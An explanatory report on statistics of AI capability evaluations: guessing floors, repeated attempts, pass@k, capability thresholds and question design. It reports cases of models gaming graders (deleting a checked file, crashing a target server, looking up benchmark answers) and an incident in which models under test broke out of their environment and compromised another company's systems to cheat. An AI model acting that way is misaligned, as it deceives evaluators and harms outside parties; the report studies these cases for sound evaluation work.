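# Separating lucky successes from reliable ability in AI capability evaluations

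## Lucky successes, reliable success and capability thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether each attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeeded. Some successes come from skill and others from guessing, a flaw in the test, or one good run among many bad ones, but they all add the same amount to the score.

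Philosophers face a version of this problem. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, begins with a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded, without exercising an ability to solve cubes. On Kikkert's account, a person who exercises an ability controls the performance, and a person who has the ability can perform the act in a variety of circumstances. Evaluators of AI models look for control by examining the record of how a model reached its answer, and for breadth by repeating attempts and varying the test items.

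### Thresholds and the two wrong verdicts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for skills that could enable severe harm, such as cyberattack or weapons development. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 think-tank primer, contrasts it with an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that follows instructions can still help a malicious user do great damage. The primer defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so the same score can matter a good deal for a trained expert with a laboratory and hardly at all for a novice without one.

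Evaluation results help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Most companies' policies describe such thresholds and compare evaluation results with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the logic as "if-then": if a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must determine whether safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could introduce new ones. Under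 the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how an evaluator sets a threshold by identifying the decision that depends on the test, the threats relevant to that decision, the abilities those threats require, and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. A threat often requires several abilities together. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security lab Irregular, gives the example of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, for which skill at phishing alone is irrelevant. In the running example from Gekker and colleagues, the decision maker worries about software developers who work inside critical infrastructure and have no security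 training. One possible threshold is a model whose code moves through the network from machine to machine and causes damage 10% of the time, which would be a failing score on an exam but is enough to give an insider a usable weapon.

Evaluators can wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a threshold (a false alarm) or that it has not (a missed capability). A false alarm leads to needless limits on development and deployment, and people may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger appears. Gekker and colleagues warn that a missed capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences for risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites new laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risks as those contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

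Caution can also delay work and use substantial computing power, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work consumed. Some of the delay and extra computing followed from a separate security incident in July. In September, OpenAI concluded in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If the early scores had been due to luck, much of the same delay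 and computing would have had no benefit.

Lucky successes make a false alarm more likely, but discounting them too heavily makes evaluators more likely to miss a capability, and they have little room for that error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Even negative verdicts tend to come with reservations. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research and development, but the entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* immediately qualifies how confidently the company could rule that out.

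### The task success rate

The task success rate is the probability that a given model, in a given setup, succeeds on a given item in one fresh attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write it as ρᵢ for item i. Evaluators cannot observe ρᵢ directly, so they run the model N times on the item, count the successes C, and use C/N as an estimate. Three successes in twenty attempts give an estimate of 0.15. No successes in twenty give an estimate of 0, but this does not establish that the true rate is zero, because a model with a true rate of 0.05 will fail all twenty attempts about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

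The success rate depends on the setup as well as on the model. Better prompts, tools or training can raise it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. A lenient grader also raises the rate, without any change in what the model did.

Most published scores are averages over many items, and an average leaves out how success is spread among them. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a population of two tasks. Call them A and B. An evaluator who draws a task at random gets A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The model succeeds on A at a rate of 0.2 and on B at a rate of 0.8, so its average is

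0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The model's success rate is not 0.35 on either task. If B is the dangerous task, the relevant figure is the model's success rate on B, which is more than twice the average. A different model with a rate of 0.35 on both tasks would get the same score but be reliable at neither. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Swapping the two weights raises it to 0.65, though the model is no better at either task.

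*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, for a pass rate of 60%. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. If 24 of the 40 attempts succeeded, the pass rate would again be 60%. The second model is more useful to someone who needs a task done once, but the first is better for someone who needs it done every time. In practice, a test by Irregular in the GPT-6 Astra system card found that Astra solved nine of ten long cyberattack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

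### Where undeserved successes come from

Suppose an item asks which of four reagents a chemical synthesis needs, and a model that knows no chemistry happens to pick the right one. This is a blind guess with a one in four chance of success. That chance is also the item's guessing floor, the score expected from answering at random.

A model that knows enough chemistry to reject two of four reagents, and picks at random between the other two, will be right half the time. Its correct answers are hard to score because they come partly from knowledge and partly from luck. Gekker and colleagues point to WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, on which a model gets the same mark whether it guessed, eliminated wrong answers or fully understood the question.

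A model can succeed because a cue or leak gives the answer away. For example, if the correct option is always the longest, the model may learn to pick the longest. The scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes this "semi-informed" guessing, which relies on surface features, from guessing with no information. In tests where models can use tools, the leak may come from the internet. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found that models looked up walkthroughs and answers for hacking challenges on the benchmark Cybench, and that this produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of their logs.

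Sometimes the model itself causes the leak. According to CSIS, the security incident of July 2026 began when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. The results were worthless as solutions to the set tasks, but the break-in was better evidence of hacking skill than the tasks were. An evaluator who only deleted the successes would have lost that evidence.

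A success can also come from a rare good run of a random process. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same item can proceed quite differently. For example, a model might write an attack program that works only if the model has correctly guessed the layout of the target's memory, which happens in one attempt out of twenty.

A success can also be the grader's mistake, as when a grader passes a laboratory protocol that reads well but would not work. Models can exploit a weak grader, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the score depended on matching the output to the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, output an empty string and got a nearly perfect score. On Hamin and Edelman's internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the model succeeded in at least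 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

A sixth kind of luck lies in which questions are chosen for the test. If an evaluator draws 20 questions from a pool of 1,000 and too many happen to come from the one area the model knows well, the score will be too high even though no single answer was lucky. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Milletarì and Kundu quantified the difference in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, where the average success rate was 0.48. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) of 0.025. Accounting for there being only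 20 tasks gives 0.073, nearly three times as large. More attempts at the same tasks would barely reduce this error, and they cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Why no single correction removes them all

The six kinds of luck behave differently when the model tries the same item again, and a success means something different in each case.

| Source | On fresh attempts at the same item | What a success shows about the model |
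|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | Recurs at the guessing floor | Nothing |
| Guess after elimination | Recurs at a rate above the floor | Partial knowledge |
| Cue or leak | Usually recurs every time | Nothing about the intended skill, perhaps something about another |
| Rare good run | Recurs at the task success rate | A real but unreliable ability |
| Grader's mistake | Often recurs, if the fault is systematic | Nothing, or skill at fooling graders |
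| Draw of items | Does not change | Real ability on those items |

Repeating a test helps separate rare good runs from reliable ability. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of one half would do that in only about one of every 4,096 sets of 12 runs, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, repetition alone could not rule out a leaked solution, which would also have worked in every run. Formula scoring, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, cannot correct for a leak either, because a model that has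 the answers makes no errors to penalise.

Inspecting the model's output has a different limit, which *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) illustrates with a simple model of a test-taker that knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If K = 0.6 and each question has four options, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Lucky guesses account for 0.1 of that 0.7, or one correct answer in seven. Under these assumptions, no signal computed from the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the evaluator can estimate how many correct answers were lucky but cannot identify them.

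*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents diagnose the root causes of faults, checks whether each correct diagnosis is based on evidence. Depending on the model, between 15% and 23% of correct diagnoses were not, and this share was not clearly lower for stronger models.

Evaluators also shouldn't discount every rare success. The chemistry guesser scores 25% because each question has four options. With ten options it would score 10%, and outside the test, where nobody supplies options, it would rarely be right. The attack program's 5% reflects the model's ability, since typing random characters would almost never produce a working attack. That rate carries over to real targets if they resemble those in the test. Anterola and colleagues model the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability that each succeeds, times the harm per success. At 5%,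 a thousand attempts a year would mean about fifty successful attacks.

### The order of work

Whether that 5% should count against a threshold depends on the threat, so evaluators need to decide what kind of success the threshold refers to before they write any questions. They can then write questions that are hard to guess, which reduces how much they need to adjust the scores later. After testing, they correct the score for guesses, blanks and refusals. If they have results from many models, they can also estimate guessing with item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer test-takers' abilities and questions' properties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

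Next, evaluators have the model attempt each item repeatedly. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when one success is enough for an attacker, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, when the threat requires dependable performance. They then audit the successes for leaks and grading errors before comparing the result with the threshold. If they find a leak, they repair the item and run it again.

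## Deciding what kind of success the threshold is about

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, but "can" doesn't specify how often. Some harms need only one success. Others grow with the share of attempts that succeed, and some need every step in a long series to succeed.

An intruder who wants one company's files needs to get in only once. A fraudster who sends a thousand scam messages a day gains in proportion to how many work, so a model with a 5% success rate is worth about a tenth as much to them as one with a 50% rate. Someone who follows a model's instructions to grow a pathogen needs every step to work, because an unnoticed early mistake spoils everything after it.

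### Three questions about the actor

Which of these applies can differ even between threats with the same name. "Cyberattack" covers both an intruder who can try all year and one who gets a single chance. Evaluators therefore need to ask how many tries the actor has, whether the actor can recognise a success, and what the actor loses or reveals by failing.

The number of tries depends mostly on money, materials and time. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. The team synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16, or about 5%, yielded viable viruses. If the team could have tested only ten designs, its chance of getting at least one viable virus would have been a little over 40%, assuming all the designs were equally promising.

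Extra tries are worth little to someone who can't tell which of them worked. The phage researchers had laboratory screening to find their 16 successes. Suppose instead that a person holds fifty recipes, each with a 5% chance of being right, and has no way to compare them. That person must pick one blindly and is no better off than with a single recipe. An imperfect check helps less than one might expect. If it accepts 90% of good recipes and 10% of bad ones, the chance that an accepted recipe is good is

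(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two out of three accepted recipes would still be wrong, because there are so many more bad recipes to begin with.

Failures can have more serious consequences in the real world than in a test. A failed attack on a practice target uses up some computing time. On a real network, it may set off an alarm, and the defender can then repair the weakness or trace the attacker. In a laboratory, a failed batch may use up materials that the actor can't easily replace.

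### Three worked cases

Take a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, and an actor with 50 free tries who can see at once whether each has worked. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Doubling the model's success rate to 10% would raise this to over 99%. The actor already expects to succeed, so a more reliable model adds little except speed.

Now suppose that each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and stops the actor for good. An attempt can succeed (probability 0.05), fail and get the actor caught (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095), or fail unnoticed (0.855). An unnoticed failure just returns the actor to the start, so the result depends on how likely success is compared with capture:

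0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.34.

This holds even if the actor has unlimited tries. Reliability matters much more here, since doubling the success rate raises the figure from 34% to 53%. Halving the chance of detection instead raises it to 51%.

The last case is a procedure with ten steps, each of which the model gets right 90% of the time. The actor can't check any step before going on to the next. The chance that all ten are right is

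0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An evaluator who tested the steps separately would report 90%, compared with 5% for the attacker who risks capture, even though the two actors have nearly the same chance of succeeding. But if the actor can see that a step has failed and repeat it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole procedure succeeds 90% of the time.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but real attempts often aren't. An average success rate of 5% across many networks could mean that the model always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the rest. Fifty tries at a particular network would then be no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who didn't care which network they got into could still try fifty different ones and have a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

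### Why a rare success may be worth little

The clearest case for discounting rare successes is a novice in a laboratory. The novice asks a model for help because they lack the knowledge to do the work alone, so they also can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. If the model gives the right protocol once in twenty attempts, the novice has no way to pick it out from the nineteen wrong ones.

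Two results that CSIS cites fit this argument. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle how much later models would help. Participants' lack of practical laboratory skill could also explain the result, even if the models gave good advice.

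Developers have used similar reasoning about their own models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Anthropic described consistent success on one group of hacking challenges as a likely minimum for meaningful help with real operations. It reasoned that real systems tend to run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated intrusion attempts.

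The argument is weaker for hacking than for biology because an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. Anthropic's point about resistance to repeated attempts concerns how many tries the attacker gets, which varies by target. Attacking a company that closely monitors its network resembles the case with a 10% chance of capture. An attacker who can copy the target's software and practise on it in private has something closer to 50 free tries.

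Brooker (2026) argues more generally against counting one success in many tries. People who use AI agents and see one success in ten are annoyed by the nine failures. They also tend to want several steps done, and are happy only if all of them work. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable checking and no human in the loop, where the chance of success grows quickly with each extra try while the cost grows only in proportion to the number of tries. Some automated attacks fit that exception quite well, because one program launches the attack, another checks whether it got in, and no person has to deal with the failures.

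### Why attackers can use rare successes

When OpenAI tests its own defences, a single successful attack is enough for the model to fail. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran automated attackers that tried over several turns to obtain harmful help, adapting to the model's answers. If an attacker had a budget of n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Under this rule, a defence that stops 99% of attacks would have a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of passing against 100 independent attacks.

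Critics want developers to take the same view of dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at each task when testing their skill at AI research and development. In practice, people can often try several times, or easily pick out the best of several outputs. Google DeepMind also allowed only one attempt and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

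The model had not improved between the two scores. A model that solves a task on 15% of attempts would solve it at least once in eight independent tries about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73), although a score averaged over different tasks needn't follow that formula. A user can expect the lower score from one attempt, but getting the higher one takes several attempts and a dependable way to choose the best.

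For AI research, the higher number is often more relevant. A researcher who wants a program to run faster can time every version the model wrote and keep the fastest. Choosing the best of eight research plans is harder, because finding out which is best may mean carrying them all out. The rescoring is a good argument for allowing several attempts when the actor has something like the test's grader, but it doesn't automatically apply to the novice with the protocols.

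Some evaluations report single-attempt scores because of a gap in testing, not because of a deliberate judgment about the threat. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, which means running a model N times and keeping the best result. The admission appears in the published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

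### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Anthropic initially counted rare successes. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included warning tests for the skills a model would need to survive and spread on its own. The example tasks included writing a simple worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks.

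Anthropic's stated reason was that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". The company later used the same rule on a suite of five tasks when it evaluated Claude 3.

If the true success rate on a task is p, the chance of passing it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With five tasks, "at least half" means three or more. The table gives the results if the rate is the same on all five tasks and the attempts are independent.

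| True success rate per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The rule is rather imprecise for a single task. A model with the 10% success rate Anthropic had in mind would fail the task about one time in three, and a model with a 2% rate would pass it almost one time in five. Requiring a model to pass three of five tasks makes the result more reliable, but a model with a 5% rate on every task would still reach the warning level in about a third of evaluations.

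Anthropic could tolerate some false alarms because it had designed the tests to trigger at a level of ability somewhat below the one it was concerned about. It described the 50% requirement as conservative for that reason. If a model reached the warning level before the required containment measures were ready, the company would pause training and analyse whether the test had been too cautious. A pause could be expensive, but the rule didn't require Anthropic to treat every warning as proof of danger.

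The rule makes sense only for tasks that are very hard to complete by chance, such as writing a working worm. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random would get at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94), and so would pass. The difficulty that rules out guessing also made the tasks expensive to run. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, so ten attempts at each of five tasks could cost about $50,000.

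### Turning rare successes into common ones

Anthropic's reason is a prediction about what further work on the model would achieve. That work could include reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt a task many times and adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. In 1,000 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate produces about 100 successes to learn from, while a model with a 0.01% rate will probably produce none. Getting a model to succeed sometimes can therefore be harder than improving it from occasional to usual success.

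This kind of training needs a grader that can tell success from failure. That makes the prediction most plausible in fields such as hacking, where an actor could often have retried anyway. The successes also need to come from a method rather than chance. If a model picked the right reagent at random from a list of four, rewarding the lucky attempts could teach it the answer to that question but very little chemistry.

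Most of the evidence that low scores can rise quickly concerns better test setups. Stein-Perlman gives the example of cybersecurity tests by Meta that other researchers repeated with better elicitation, raising the model's performance on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. In another example, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 on a subset of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

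These examples show that a low score can conceal a much stronger ability, which is one of the assumptions behind Anthropic's rule. They don't show how often this happens, or that training on a few successes would have the same effect. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. The model scored 100% on tests that were too easy to show whether it had them.

Evaluators can get some idea of which low success rates are likely to rise by reading the failed attempts. In guidelines from March 2024, METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a bug fix or a little training should remove it. For instance, the model may give up early with plenty of its computing budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.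 METR recommends that evaluators repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes. It also recommends that they try to reduce real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, then let any that remain in the final test stand.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model succeeds once in twenty attempts, and in fifteen of the nineteen failures it gave up early. If the evaluator counts those fifteen runs as successes, as METR's guidelines permit, the score rises from 5% to 80%. If faulty reasoning caused all nineteen failures, the score stays at 5%. METR also describes an intermediate group of failures, called trade-offs, where an easy fix for one set of tasks may cause problems on another. An agent that runs out of budget because it checks its work too carefully could be told to hurry, but it might then make careless mistakes on other tasks.

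METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that the different kinds of failure behave as it expected. Anthropic also presented its prediction as an expectation. The one-in-ten rule is therefore based more on caution than on data. It's a reasonable precaution when failures look spurious, but a weak one when the model repeatedly misunderstands the problem.

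Who would improve the model also matters. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, can train it further. A customer using a chat window usually can't, but many customers can try many prompts, which METR gives as a separate reason to measure what a model could do with moderate extra effort. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly matches its testing to the access an adversary is likely to have, and includes further training if it plans to release the weights.

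### How developers word their thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, doesn't specify a success rate in its threshold definitions. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition doesn't specify how many attempts the model may need for each system. The Critical level for AI self-improvement does include a number, but it measures speed. One way to reach that level is to achieve a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

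OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The final decision is a judgement based on all the available evidence. When the company concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it again described what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

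Astra's results in Irregular's test would justify the word "can" on most readings. A model that solved the same scenarios at least once, but with an average success rate of 9% instead of Astra's 59%, would be much harder to classify. OpenAI may change the wording, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

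Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, also defines its capability thresholds without a success rate. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

One of Anthropic's thresholds indirectly limits how unreliable a model can be and still meet it. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Suppose that one attempt at a task costs as much as paying a person to do it, and that checking the result is free. The model would then need a success rate of at least 20%, which means one success per five attempts on average. If an attempt cost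 a hundredth as much as the person, 0.2% would be enough. Checking research is seldom free, so the required rate would be higher in practice, and the cost of checking might determine whether a model meets the threshold.

Test scores may also play only a small part in the decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most autonomy tests that they no longer provided a useful limit, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Respondents to such a survey may disagree about how often a model must succeed before it can replace a colleague.

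Leaving a universal success rate out of a threshold makes sense, because the same rate can be alarming for one threat and harmless for another. But without a stated rate, "consistently" could mean 60% of the time or 99%, and a developer can choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Stein-Perlman makes a related complaint that Google DeepMind gave its verdict on biological and other weapons without saying what result would have changed it.

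Evaluators can avoid this by working backwards from the harm before they run the test. Suppose they decide a 50% chance of the actor succeeding is too high. With 50 free and checkable tries, the actor reaches that level if the model succeeds in 1.4% of attempts. If each failure carries a 10% chance of being stopped, the model needs a success rate of 9.1%. If the task has ten steps that the actor can't check, the model must succeed at each step 93.3% of the time. These rates call for different tests. A model with a 1.4% success rate would fail all twenty attempts in a twenty-attempt test about three-quarters of the time, so an evaluator concerned about the actor with 50 free tries would need to run many more.

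## Writing questions that are hard to guess

An evaluator will struggle to detect a success rate of 1.4% or 9% with four-option questions, because random guessing already gets 25% of them right. Penalizing wrong answers can correct the average afterwards, but the guesses still add noise. It's better to start with questions on which guesses rarely succeed.

### How the format sets the floor

If a question has C options and one right answer, a random guess has a 1/C chance of being correct. Reducing this chance to 1% by adding options would take 99 plausible wrong answers per question.

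Asking for several judgments at once lowers the chance of a lucky guess much faster. If a model must select all the true statements from a list of n, and only the exact selection earns credit, a guesser who flips a coin for each statement succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. An evaluator can do the same with an existing multiple-choice question by asking a separate yes/no question about each option and giving credit only if every answer is right.

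| Format | Blind guesser's chance of success | What can still earn undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer among four options | 25% | Guesses, elimination, cues in the options |
| One right answer among ten options | 10% | The same, and extra options may add cues |
| Five options, one yes/no query for each | 1/32 ≈ 3.1% | Cues in the wording of each option |
| Select all that are true, four statements | 1/16 ≈ 6.3% | Knowing how many statements are true |
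| Select all that are true, ten statements | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1% | The same |
| Four options, asked three times in different orders, all three needed | 1/64 ≈ 1.6% | Cues that survive reordering |
| Open-ended answer | Close to zero | Wrong answers that the grader passes |

The floors for "select all" questions hold only if the guesser doesn't know how many statements are true. A guesser who knows that exactly two of four are true has only six possible selections, so the floor rises from 1/16 to 1/6. One of OpenAI's biology tests listed five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that the answer was always exactly one, but some interim versions worked it out from an identifier in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". If credit required the exact selection, that knowledge would have raised the floor from 3% to 20%, on a test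 where the company's threshold was 30%. The leak contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods. It converts 20 pencil-and-paper tests of visual cognition into VisFactor, a benchmark for models that accept images, and cuts the average chance score from 22.47% to 2.89%. Seven tests with five options were changed to have one yes/no question per option. Other tests group related items, such as eight judgments about rotations of the same card, and give credit only if all are right, so the chance of passing those eight by guessing is about 0.4% (0.5⁸). In a test of identifying which building lies on the shortest route across a map, the model must also give the same answer when the start and end points are swapped, which lowers the chance score from 10%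 to 1%.

For questions about whether figure A matches figure B, they added the statement "A differs from B" and versions of both statements with the figures swapped. A model earns credit only if it gets all four right, which a coin-flipper does 6.25% of the time. A model that answers "yes" to everything always gets exactly two right, so it never earns credit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to every question in all three tests that used this format. It scored zero on each, but would have scored 50% on ordinary yes/no questions if half the correct answers were "yes".

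Grouping also lowers the scores of models that do have the skill. GPT-5.5 made 88% of the card judgments correctly but got all eight right for only half the cards. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all eight right for only about 36% of the cards (0.8812⁸ ≈ 0.36), so its errors must have been concentrated on certain cards.

### All-or-nothing credit in the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tests a dangerous capability with all-or-nothing scoring. The version that OpenAI uses has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, written and peer-reviewed by virologists. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess has between a 0.1% and 6.3% chance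 of earning credit, depending on the number of statements.

The 36 experts SecureBio recruited scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. A few months earlier, SecureBio had measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which was already higher than any expert had scored on the test.

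Blind guessing can't explain scores like these, but they make it hard to infer how much a model knows. Suppose every question had six statements and errors were independent. The experts' 22.1% would then correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23), and Astra's 55.78% to about 91%. A 13-point gap in accuracy per statement would therefore produce a 34-point gap in scores. A model that judged 60% of statements correctly would score less than 5%, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.6% expected from guessing.

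All-or-nothing credit suits threats in which one unnoticed mistake ruins the whole procedure. But it understates the danger from an experienced scientist who can test suggestions one at a time, because a model that is right about most of them could still help that person a lot. Evaluators can publish the accuracy per statement next to the main score without more testing, as long as they also point out that random guessing would get 50%.

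### When the options give the answer away

The 1/C floor assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer will find every option equally attractive. To test that assumption, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was none, and then measured its accuracy on items not used in training.

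| Benchmark | Blind chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

Adding options to MMLU did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, raising the number of options from four to ten. Blind chance fell by 15 points, but accuracy from the options alone rose slightly. Assuming the trained model guessed at random when it found no cue, it found usable cues in about 19% of MMLU questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions. MMLU-Pro also leaves out many easy questions, which may explain some of the difference. But Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern in other benchmarks with machine-written options, and they suspect that such options make the problem worse.

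Cleaning up a benchmark may not help either. The two-option version of TruthfulQA in the table is a revision, released after researchers showed that picking the odd one out among the original four options often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the commonsense sentence-completion test HellaSwag, was meant to reduce this kind of shortcut, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

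These results show that the options contain cues, but not how much a model relies on them when it can also read the question. Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted with only the MMLU-Pro options, without being trained to find cues. For that model, 10% is clearly too low a floor, while 41% may be too high. Evaluators can run the same check on the model they are testing by hiding the questions and measuring how far its score exceeds 1/C.

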